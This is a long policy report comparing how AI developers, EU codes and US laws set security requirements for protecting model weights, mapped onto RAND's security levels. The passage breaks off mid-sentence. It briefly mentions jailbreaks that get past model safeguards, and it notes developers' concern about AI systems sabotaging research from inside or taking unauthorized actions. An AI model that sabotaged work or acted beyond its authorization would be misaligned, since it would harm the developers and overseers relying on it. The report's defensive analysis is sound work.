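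Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 security for a model that could either significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons, or do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against states. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard.

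ASL-3 also requires Anthropic to model threats, control access to the weights, monitor its systems and plan independent tests by expert hackers. Anthropic expects this work to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, including those in security-adjacent roles, which is broadly in line with RAND's SL3 benchmark. It lists RAND's 2024 report among the guidance to follow "where appropriate," but does not commit to meeting any of the report's levels.

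### The employees ASL-3 leaves out

The last row of the table dates from May 14, 2025. Before then, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision."

Leaving sophisticated insiders out of the standard is a bigger change than it sounds because Anthropic defines sophistication by access, not skill. A researcher who knows nothing about hacking is a sophisticated insider if they can request an hour on a server that processes the weights, while a skilled hacker who can't request that access is a basic one. The standard therefore doesn't require protection against the employees who could steal the weights most easily.

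Anthropic gives a separate reason for each capability threshold. For CBRN weapons, it mainly worries about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft of the weights. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so they don't change the risk much. For automated research, it mainly worries about AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

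Anthropic's argument about CBRN weapons is weak in one respect, because the number of employees who could steal the weights matters less than what one of them might do with a copy. If that employee posted it online, as someone did with LLaMA's weights, many people could use the model without Anthropic's filters, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. Anthropic could still be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but that is a reason to work harder on jailbreaks, not to leave these employees out of the security standard.

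### The measures behind ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed this protection, but it couldn't rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. In its announcement, Anthropic counts more than 100 controls, including:

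- two-person authorization for access to the weights
- stricter procedures for changing its systems
- a rule that employees' computers may run only approved programs
- preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights

Anthropic had published a longer, non-binding list of plans in October 2024. It intended to end permanent high-level access to the weights and grant temporary access only after an employee gave a reason, used a hardware authentication device and got approval. It also planned to search its offices for listening devices, plant fake weights as traps for intruders, and give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights.

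Some of these measures would also hinder employees the standard does not claim to protect against. A dishonest researcher with access to the weights would still need a colleague's authorization and have to get the data out through a slow connection. RAND's benchmarks also introduce multi-person approval and output limits at SL3. Anthropic may therefore be better protected against its own staff than it promises to be. But it says it may change these measures as it learns more, and version 2.2 would let it weaken those that matter only against the excluded insiders.

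### Version 3 separates plans from recommendations

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current protections, but it no longer defines future levels as lists of controls because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it describes what a developer should be able to argue about its model and which attackers the argument should cover.

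The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. For each capability threshold, it gives Anthropic's own plan alongside a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. Three of the thresholds involve theft:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, with precautions against opportunistic theft |
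| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse | The same argument for well-resourced groups, which would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams in fields such as AI | Run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | The same argument for everyone, including teams backed by top states, and for insiders with the highest access; again, roughly SL4 |

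Anthropic refers to SL4 only in the recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Its reason, which resembles Google's argument about collective action, is that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Anthropic could therefore carry out its full plan for a model that designs new biological weapons and still fall well short of what it thinks the industry needs. ASL-3 does not cover targeted state attacks, most of which SL4 is meant to stop.

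The recommendation for automated research also seems too low to meet its goal. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even a team backed by a top state won't become significantly more dangerous by stealing the weights. But SL4 isn't meant to stop a top state's highest-priority operations, and a model that could replace a company's whole research staff would be an obvious target for such an operation. Google's recommendation of SL4 at a similar threshold has the same weakness.

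Anthropic leaves room to adjust the level. It says developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible" safety regime, and members of the regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats. If the United States and China both joined one, an American developer might need less protection. The right security level would then depend partly on diplomacy, and a developer would have to be confident that the other members weren't cheating.

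Anthropic's recommendations for insiders are much stricter than those in ASL-3. For automated research, it wants developers to restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, so that none of them could use the model to help cause a catastrophe. The restrictions cover misuse inside the company as well as theft.

### When Anthropic would hold back a model

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't meet a required security standard, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to a small isolated network. If no such measure was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also stop training any model that was at least as capable until the security was ready.

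In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a model for safety reasons in only two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay its work until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards and delay if necessary. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

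GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause but says that the company isn't lowering any of its existing protections. The change weakens what Anthropic promises about future models but doesn't necessarily make today's weights easier to steal.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its security measures and their effectiveness, with sensitive details removed. It must keep to those measures or report any notable departures. Its policy requires an outside review of the report only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version also leaves out a lot.

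### OpenAI's list of practices

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement, for example, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024.

OpenAI requires the same security practices for a High model in any of the three areas:

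- **Threat models:** systematic study of how attackers could reach the model, with regular updates
- **Layers of defense:** physical security, separated networks, isolated workloads and encryption
- **Access:** strict limits based on people's jobs, with strong multi-factor authentication and regular reviews
- **Development and suppliers:** code reviews, vetted suppliers and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure
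- **Operations:** monitoring by on-call staff at all hours, prompt repairs and simulated attacks
- **Audits:** regular checks by outside auditors, with key results summarized publicly

OpenAI describes the attackers it defends against only as "external and internal adversaries." That could mean anyone from an amateur hacker or a careless contractor to a foreign intelligence service and a senior engineer it has recruited. OpenAI says its practices align with established standards such as SP 800-53, but it doesn't choose one of the baselines for that standard. An auditor could therefore confirm that each practice exists without learning which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

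It is also unclear how binding the list is. OpenAI introduces it with "We will require the following practices," but places it in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards and warns at the start of the appendix that these are not a definitive list of what it will apply to a given launch. The "will require" sentence probably takes precedence because it is specifically about the security practices.

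The framework lists no security controls for Critical models. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is stricter than requiring a particular security level, because work has to stop if the standard isn't ready. But OpenAI decides what the standard is and when it has met it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

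### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, August 7, 2026). A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI said it was introducing stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption," isolated test environments and restricted network access. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

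Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. Untrusted code, including code written by a model, now had to run in stronger sandboxes. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service wouldn't be enough for an attacker to reach the internet or other internal networks. It was also removing vulnerable shared services, reducing permanent access rights and using its own models to test the defenses continuously. It required the strictest safeguards for Astra and for cyber work in general, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

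OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said such a model could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorized actions itself. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on August 28, after introducing the new safety and security requirements.

OpenAI did not mention a third possibility, that someone steals the weights. Most of its safeguards against malicious users wouldn't work on a stolen copy, including the training that helped Astra refuse 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks. The network controls would probably also make theft harder, and on August 7 OpenAI had promised to protect the weights better. But none of the three posts identifies who might steal the weights or sets a standard for protecting them.

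It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, yet some Astra training continued in August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, or that the stricter controls were the new standard, but it doesn't clearly make either argument in the posts. It said it would revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together.

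### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and G42

Nearly every published framework covers weight security in some form. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found the topic in all but that of Naver, a South Korean internet company. But the 2025 policies differ a lot in how specific they are.

Microsoft, xAI and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, define their security requirements by the attackers they want to stop. Microsoft rates dangerous capabilities from low to critical, and for a high-risk model it aims to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, wording that is almost the same as the title of RAND's OC3. xAI aims to stop a motivated non-state actor, which could be one amateur or a large criminal gang. G42 has its own security levels, and the higher ones should withstand state-backed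 theft attempts.

Amazon states its security requirements mostly as a list of controls, many of which are features of its own cloud service, such as encryption and isolated computing. According to METR, Amazon promises to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, so only the list gives more specific requirements.

Meta states its security requirement as an outcome. If a model reaches Meta's critical risk threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, it will stop development, limit access to a few experts, and prevent hacking and exfiltration as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could meet that condition with weak security if stronger security would cost too much. Meta also doesn't specify which attackers its security should stop, so outsiders can't tell how much protection would be enough.

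The four forms compare as follows:

| Form | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RAND level cited | Google's recommendations; Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | Whether the developer must follow RAND's benchmark, and whether it has committed to the level |
| Attacker described | Anthropic's ASL-3; Microsoft; xAI; G42 | Which measures the developer will take, and often how strong the attacker is |
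| Controls listed | OpenAI at High; Amazon | Which attackers the controls should stop |
| Outcome promised | Meta | Both the attacker and the measures |

Some developers state their security requirements in more than one form. For instance, Anthropic adds requirements about method to its list of attackers, and Microsoft gives examples of controls for its high-risk models.

### Translating ASL-3 into a RAND level

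Outsiders might try to compare these policies by matching each one to the nearest RAND level. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is a good test of this method because it describes attackers in unusual detail. Each row below gives a statement by Anthropic and an inference from it that neither Anthropic nor RAND has confirmed.

| Anthropic's position | Inference | Nearest RAND term | How well it holds |
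|---|---|---|---|
| Organized cybercrime and corporate espionage are in scope | These groups are about as strong as ten professionals with $1 million | OC3 | Reasonably well, though Anthropic gives no budget or team size |
| It should be "highly protected" against most attackers | The defense should usually work | "Can likely thwart" | Plausibly, though neither phrase has a probability attached |
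| State programs that target Anthropic are out of scope | Their attacks are at least standard operations by leading institutions | OC4 or OC5 | Well for leading states; less well for a state whose hackers are no better than a criminal gang |
| Employees who can get access to systems that process the weights are out of scope | These are the insiders RAND describes as having significant access | The insiders in OC3 | Very well |

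The first three rows suggest that ASL-3 corresponds to SL3, but the last row rules this out because SL3 should stop insiders as well as gangs. RAND's scale has no level between SL2 and SL3, so SL2 is probably the highest level that ASL-3 fully meets. But the SL2 label is misleading for a standard meant to stop organized cybercrime. It is more accurate to say that ASL-3 provides about SL3 security against outsiders but not against insiders with access, although this description doesn't correspond to a single RAND level.

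Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the protection it promised. Such insiders probably belong above OC3, so the nearest level would have been SL3. Changing a footnote that day lowered the translated level by one, even if Anthropic's actual security did not change. The translation covers only the protection Anthropic promises, and the company's two-person rule may well stop some of the insiders it excludes.

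### Translating OpenAI's High controls

OpenAI's list requires a different method because it hardly describes the attackers. Its mention of internal adversaries suggests SL3, since RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders. But the evidence is weak, because even basic access controls offer some protection against dishonest employees.

OpenAI's controls include on-call security staff at all hours, which RAND requires at SL2. They also include approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. This resembles RAND's SL3 rule for sensitive code, assuming OpenAI's "critical infrastructure" includes that code. SL3 also requires several people to approve each full copy of the weights, whereas OpenAI says only that access "may require additional approvals."

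Other items fit more than one level. OpenAI promises "consistent patching" but gives no deadline, so the phrase could mean the 21 days that RAND allows for production systems at SL2 or the two days it allows for some critical updates at SL3. OpenAI also wants multiple layers of defense but doesn't say whether they must be independent, as RAND requires at SL3.

The best guess is between SL2 and SL3, but the list doesn't establish even SL2. RAND expects a developer at SL2 to keep weights off laptops and search its network for stray copies, and the list doesn't explicitly require either. OpenAI may well do both anyway, but another company could let a researcher keep the weights on an encrypted work laptop and still claim to follow every item on the list.

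## Security requirements in law and codes of practice

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring AI developers to reach a particular RAND level. The EU came closest, with a draft code of practice that set SL3 as a minimum, but the final version lets each developer decide which attackers to defend against. California requires developers to publish their security practices and follow them. These rules make some security commitments enforceable, though developers still write most of the commitments themselves.

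### The EU's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to give them an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection," but it doesn't define "adequate." The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives developers one way to show that they comply.

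The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked developers to meet at least RAND's SL3 security goal or an equivalent. METR accordingly wrote "at least RAND SL3 security goals" into a sample framework for companies to adapt.

The final Code, published in July 2025, dropped the RAND level. Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* instead requires each developer to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the developer's models.

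The developer then has to take measures that meet its goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists measures such as preventing unauthorized network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

This change is smaller than it looks, because the SL3 goal is also defined in terms of attackers. But the final Code omits RAND's description of how strong those attackers are. "Non-state" attackers could range from one amateur working for a weekend to OC3's team of ten professionals, so two developers could both plan for non-state attackers and end up with very different security.

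In their statement accompanying the final text, the experts who led the drafting mention only difficult trade-offs and legal constraints and don't explain the change, so the two explanations here are guesses. The experts may have wanted to give developers more freedom, since the Code encourages alternative methods that work equally well at lower cost. But the third draft already allowed an equivalent to SL3, so this is probably not the whole explanation. They may also have been reluctant to judge compliance with a European law by an American nonprofit's research report.

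Under the Code, developers also define their own risk tiers and describe the security each tier needs. They can still choose a RAND level for this, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does. It requires the company to meet the SL3 goal before developing a model that can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR says the Code doesn't prescribe this choice.

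The Code also requires developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest tier they have already reached. This is useful because a developer that takes its forecast seriously has a reason to start the slowest security projects early.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense, but if open-weight models keep improving at their current pace, the commitment could stop applying to a new model about a year after its release. The comparison is also harder when a model is weaker overall than the open-weight model but better at, say, designing pathogens.

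### What the Commission can now enforce

The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the Commission's powers as requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to request information probably matters most for weight security. It can ask which attackers a developer plans for and what evidence the developer has that its defenses would stop them. If a developer defined "insider" so narrowly that it excluded everyone who can reach the weights, the Commission could argue that the protection was inadequate. Access to the model is less useful, since testing shows what a thief could do with the model but not how hard it would be to steal.

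Developers that follow the Code also have to report serious security breaches, including theft of the weights, within five days. Public statistics on theft could then depend a little less on voluntary disclosure, although they would still leave out thefts that developers haven't noticed.

The Commission needs enough staff to examine these claims properly. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 developers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. A hundred people could study security in some depth at a dozen companies, but not at every company that trains a model above the threshold.

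### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

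SB 53 covers threats from insiders and outsiders but sets no minimum level of protection against either, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak security. It could still be penalized for promising SL3 and delivering SL2. The law therefore does more to make companies meet their security targets than to raise those targets.

Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices," which is a weaker duty than meeting them. RAND's SL3 control list could eventually count among these standards or best practices.

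SB 53 also has weaker requirements than the EU Code for reporting theft. It treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly, the developer might not have to report the theft to California under that part of the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* describes its transparency, safety and incident-reporting duties, which the state attorney general can enforce with civil penalties. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for reasonable protections against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and the amended law doesn't set a RAND level either.

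Illinois has gone further on checking compliance and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own security policy, but couldn't demand a stronger policy unless the law set a minimum.

### Federal rules and proposals

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. Its security conditions for some data centers were based partly on existing federal requirements for cloud services, and not on RAND's levels. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the rule.

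Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which is still in force, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft, tampering and insider threats. Congress wanted the requirements to reflect the level of risk, but it didn't create numbered security levels or adopt RAND's.

For other models, the federal government mostly relies on voluntary commitments. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger federal rules, objects that no existing law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate. This fairly describes SB 53, but not the EU's AI Act, which at least requires adequate cybersecurity.

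Several proposals would set a federal minimum or have someone judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough:

- ARI (2026) wants minimum federal standards for every covered developer's published framework.
- Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill under which the largest developers would hire government-licensed verifiers to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.
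- MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports on a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell for NIST to write standards based on risk, with independent audits before release.
- Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) covers Senate talks about a duty to take reasonable precautions, which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove.

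None of these accounts gives a specific level for weight security. Reuters couldn't determine what the senators would consider "reasonable."

Weight theft may be one of the easier subjects for Congress to agree on. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests requiring companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights, though no case has been publicly confirmed. The president would probably veto a bill, so even broad support might not be enough to make it law.

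### A government scale for hazards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a federal proposal that circulated in November without an author's or sponsor's name. It would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies define hazard levels for AI models based on their capabilities, and set the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

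Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models to check that safeguards match the risk and protect the models from theft and misuse. This would remove two weaknesses of current policies, which let developers choose their own requirements and be the only judges of whether they have met them.

Unlike RAND's ladder, this scale would rate a model's hazard and set the protection required at each hazard level. The proposal cites the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels as precedents, although biosafety levels, like RAND's, rate only the protection. A combined scale could be easier for the public to understand. But if officials announced only that a model was at hazard level 3, outsiders wouldn't know whether its developer had put the level 3 safeguards in place or had much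 better security than required.

The agencies could avoid this confusion by using RAND's ladder for the security part. For example, they could require SL3 at one hazard level and SL4 at the next, then report the achieved security level separately. They would still have to decide which hazards justify which level, and the proposal gives them only six months to publish the whole scheme. By comparison, the SL5 Task Force took about a year to issue a first draft covering part of one security level.

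### Lessons from other industries

For the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared security rules in US industries such as chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They concluded that a successful system needs a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure.

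For years, the electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards that some companies didn't fully follow. The industry group that ran them, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), asked Congress for help and in 2005 gained the power to penalize those companies. Current frontier AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness where no law backs them.

An oversight body needs enough staff as well as legal power. The office that enforces US health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, worked so slowly that some agencies used uncertified services. A government body that took months to approve each change to a developer's security could similarly tempt developers to bypass it.

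Poor tests can also produce false confidence. Some of the scanning tools used to check companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies received certificates. The danger would be greater for model weights, because checking whether a system can stop a criminal gang is much harder than scanning it for known flaws.

Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which system produces the best security, because too little information about security performance is public. Their four elements are a sensible list of what tends to go wrong, but they don't prove that a system with all four would stop a determined thief.

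### Naming a level or naming an attacker

Suppose a developer could probably stop a gang of ten professional hackers, but one of its senior researchers could copy the weights alone. Whether it complies depends on how the rule is written:

| What the rule requires | Result |
|---|---|
| Meet the SL3 goal, as in the EU's third draft | The developer fails, because SL3 covers insiders with significant access. |
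| Define the attackers and stop them, as in the final EU Code | The developer must plan for insiders, but can argue that its goal doesn't include one this well placed. The Commission may disagree. |
| Publish security practices and follow them, as in California | The developer passes if its description is accurate and it keeps its promises. |
| Take reasonable precautions, as in the Senate talks | The result depends on what officials or courts consider reasonable. |

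Naming SL3 in a law or code sets the same minimum for every developer, leaves regulators less to argue about, and makes security less of a competitive disadvantage. But a law that also adopted RAND's benchmarks would make research advice legally binding, including higher-level measures that experts still dispute.

A law that cited RAND's 2024 report could also be out of date already, because RAND has probably revised its list of SL3 attacks or their scores since then. If the law instead adopted whatever RAND published next, a private organization could change companies' legal duties without a vote. A government agency responsible for updating the requirements might also fail to keep them current. Mitch and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security had left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade.

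A rule that names an attacker avoids much of this, because "stop organized criminals" can remain a sensible goal while the necessary defenses change. But a developer has an incentive to assume the criminals are weak. A regulator could limit this by specifying the attacker's team size, time, budget and starting access, as RAND does for OC3, without requiring the measures RAND lists.

The best compromise is probably for the law to set that goal and for an agency to maintain a list of measures that would normally be enough to meet it. Developers could use other measures if they showed that these worked as well. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* similarly favors institutions that can update standards as evidence changes. Electricity regulation is a precedent for dividing the work, since NERC's members develop the standards and the federal government approves and enforces them. But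 a review found that those standards left out some recommended cybersecurity practices, so an agency that let AI companies draft the list would need enough expertise to notice what was missing.

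## Comparing developers on a common ladder

If laws specified the same attacker for every company, outsiders could compare developers directly. For now they have to convert each company's levels to a common scale, because levels with the same number can differ widely. Google's level 3 follows RAND's SL3, which is about criminal gangs and insiders. G42's Security Level 3 is meant for a much stronger attacker, closer to those at RAND's SL4 or SL5, since it should resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets. Anthropic's labels can mislead too. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, likened Anthropic's then-planned ASL-4 security standard to SL5, because it was meant to stop states (Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*).

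RAND's ladder lets readers compare developers only by the attacker each claims it can withstand. That claim means the same thing for a weak chatbot as for a model that can design viruses, whether the company calls its safeguards "High" or "ASL-3." But the comparison is misleading if one company is describing its plans and another its current systems.

### What a company aims for and what it has

ISA/IEC 62443, the series of standards for industrial control systems that RAND discusses, has separate terms for these. (It also abbreviates "security level" to SL, but its levels are not RAND's.) Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, a guide from an industrial security company, describes three types of level:

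- **Target level (SL-T):** the protection that the owner of a plant believes a system needs. The owner works this out in a risk assessment and writes it into the system's requirements.
- **Capability level (SL-C):** the protection a product can provide with its own features, if the owner sets it up properly and adds nothing else.
- **Achieved level (SL-A):** the protection the installed system actually has.

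According to Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the owner buys components with suitable capability levels, installs them, then checks that the achieved level is at least as high as the target. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019* (2019), the European edition of the part that defines capability levels for control systems, places target and achieved levels out of scope. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully advertise a product's capability level without knowing anything about the plant that will use it.

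AI developers could confuse people in the same way. A chip with good confidential computing might be capable of supporting SL4, but a developer that buys it and leaves the decryption keys on an ordinary server would achieve much less. Google's recommendation of SL3 for models that speed up AI research is a target that its data centers may or may not meet today.

A company can close the gap between the two levels by improving its security or by lowering its target. Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard to exclude more insiders in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic couldn't have met the old version, though he has no direct evidence and Anthropic gave other reasons. Either way, anyone who checked only whether the company had met its target would have missed the change.

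The industrial standard also doesn't solve the problem of trust, because the plant's owner both sets the target and checks the result. This is more acceptable for a factory, where the owner suffers much of the harm from a failure, than for a model whose theft could harm people everywhere.

### Ratings of what companies promise

Most published comparisons cover companies' promises, because those are public. The most detailed is by SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that METR had compared without scores. They rated each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company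 that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent.

The criteria for weight security measure how clearly a company states the security that a dangerous model needs and, separately, how well it describes and verifies its protective measures. Companies that did well on one often did badly on the other. Meta scored 75 percent for its stated requirements and 10 percent for its measures, while OpenAI scored 10 percent for requirements and 40 percent for measures. Amazon had the highest score for measures, 74 percent, after giving nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI and Naver scored zero on measures.

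Some of these scores are debatable. Meta's 75 percent for its requirements equals Google's, although Meta mainly promises to limit access to a few experts and doesn't identify an attacker. G42 scored highest on requirements, at 90 percent. Its level 2 is meant to make theft "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored attackers, which is more than RAND asks for at SL3. The goal is clear, but meeting it would take extraordinary security, and the score doesn't reflect whether G42 can do so. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

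Their assessment of Google is the most relevant to RAND's ladder. They gave Google credit for citing RAND levels and explaining why each one fits, but criticized the phrase "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" as vague. An outsider can't tell how far Google could depart from SL2 and still be "generally aligned." Google scored 75 percent for defining its security requirements in words and 50 percent for defining them in numbers. It was one of only two companies to score anything for numbers, because the RAND levels it cites give each attacker a budget, team size and time limit.

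Google lost points on the numbers because RAND doesn't attach a probability to "likely." This is really a criticism of RAND, and it matters when comparing developers. Two developers could claim the same level even if one considers a defense "likely" to work when it stops 60 percent of attempts and the other requires 95 percent. Against ten independent attempts, the 60 percent defense would have less than a 1 percent chance of stopping all ten, while the 95 percent defense would have about a 60 percent chance.

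Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a company can score badly despite excellent security if its policy is short, or score well while breaking its promises. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scores also predate Google's level 2+ and the third version of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores are best read as a record of what the companies promised then.

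The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI got a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These are not security grades, because none of the index's 37 indicators directly measures how well companies protect their weights. The institute states that it can't assess what companies spend on this protection because they rarely disclose it.

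The index also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, though its own reviewers decide the grades. Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but their agreement would be stronger confirmation if the two groups had worked independently.

A third rating, Stein-Perlman's scorecard AI Lab Watch, used a much stricter standard. It measured whether companies were preparing to protect their weights and code from the top states' highest-priority operations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. In a copy from July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 5 percent, Anthropic 3 percent, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek zero. He stopped maintaining the scorecard that September. A company could be solidly at SL3 and still score close to zero, because the scorecard measures preparation for something like SL5.

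### Estimates of the levels companies have reached

There seems to be no published independent test that places a frontier developer on RAND's ladder. There are only a few estimates by people who follow the subject closely.

In *Security*, a conference talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and that some were at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and had talked with people at these companies, but she described the figures as her own estimate, said that nobody had stated them publicly, and didn't assign levels to particular companies.

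Her talk suggests that even SL2 may have been too high for some of them. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. RAND's SL2 benchmark rules out this practice, so any company where it was happening had not fully implemented the benchmark.

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman went through four companies using their public statements:

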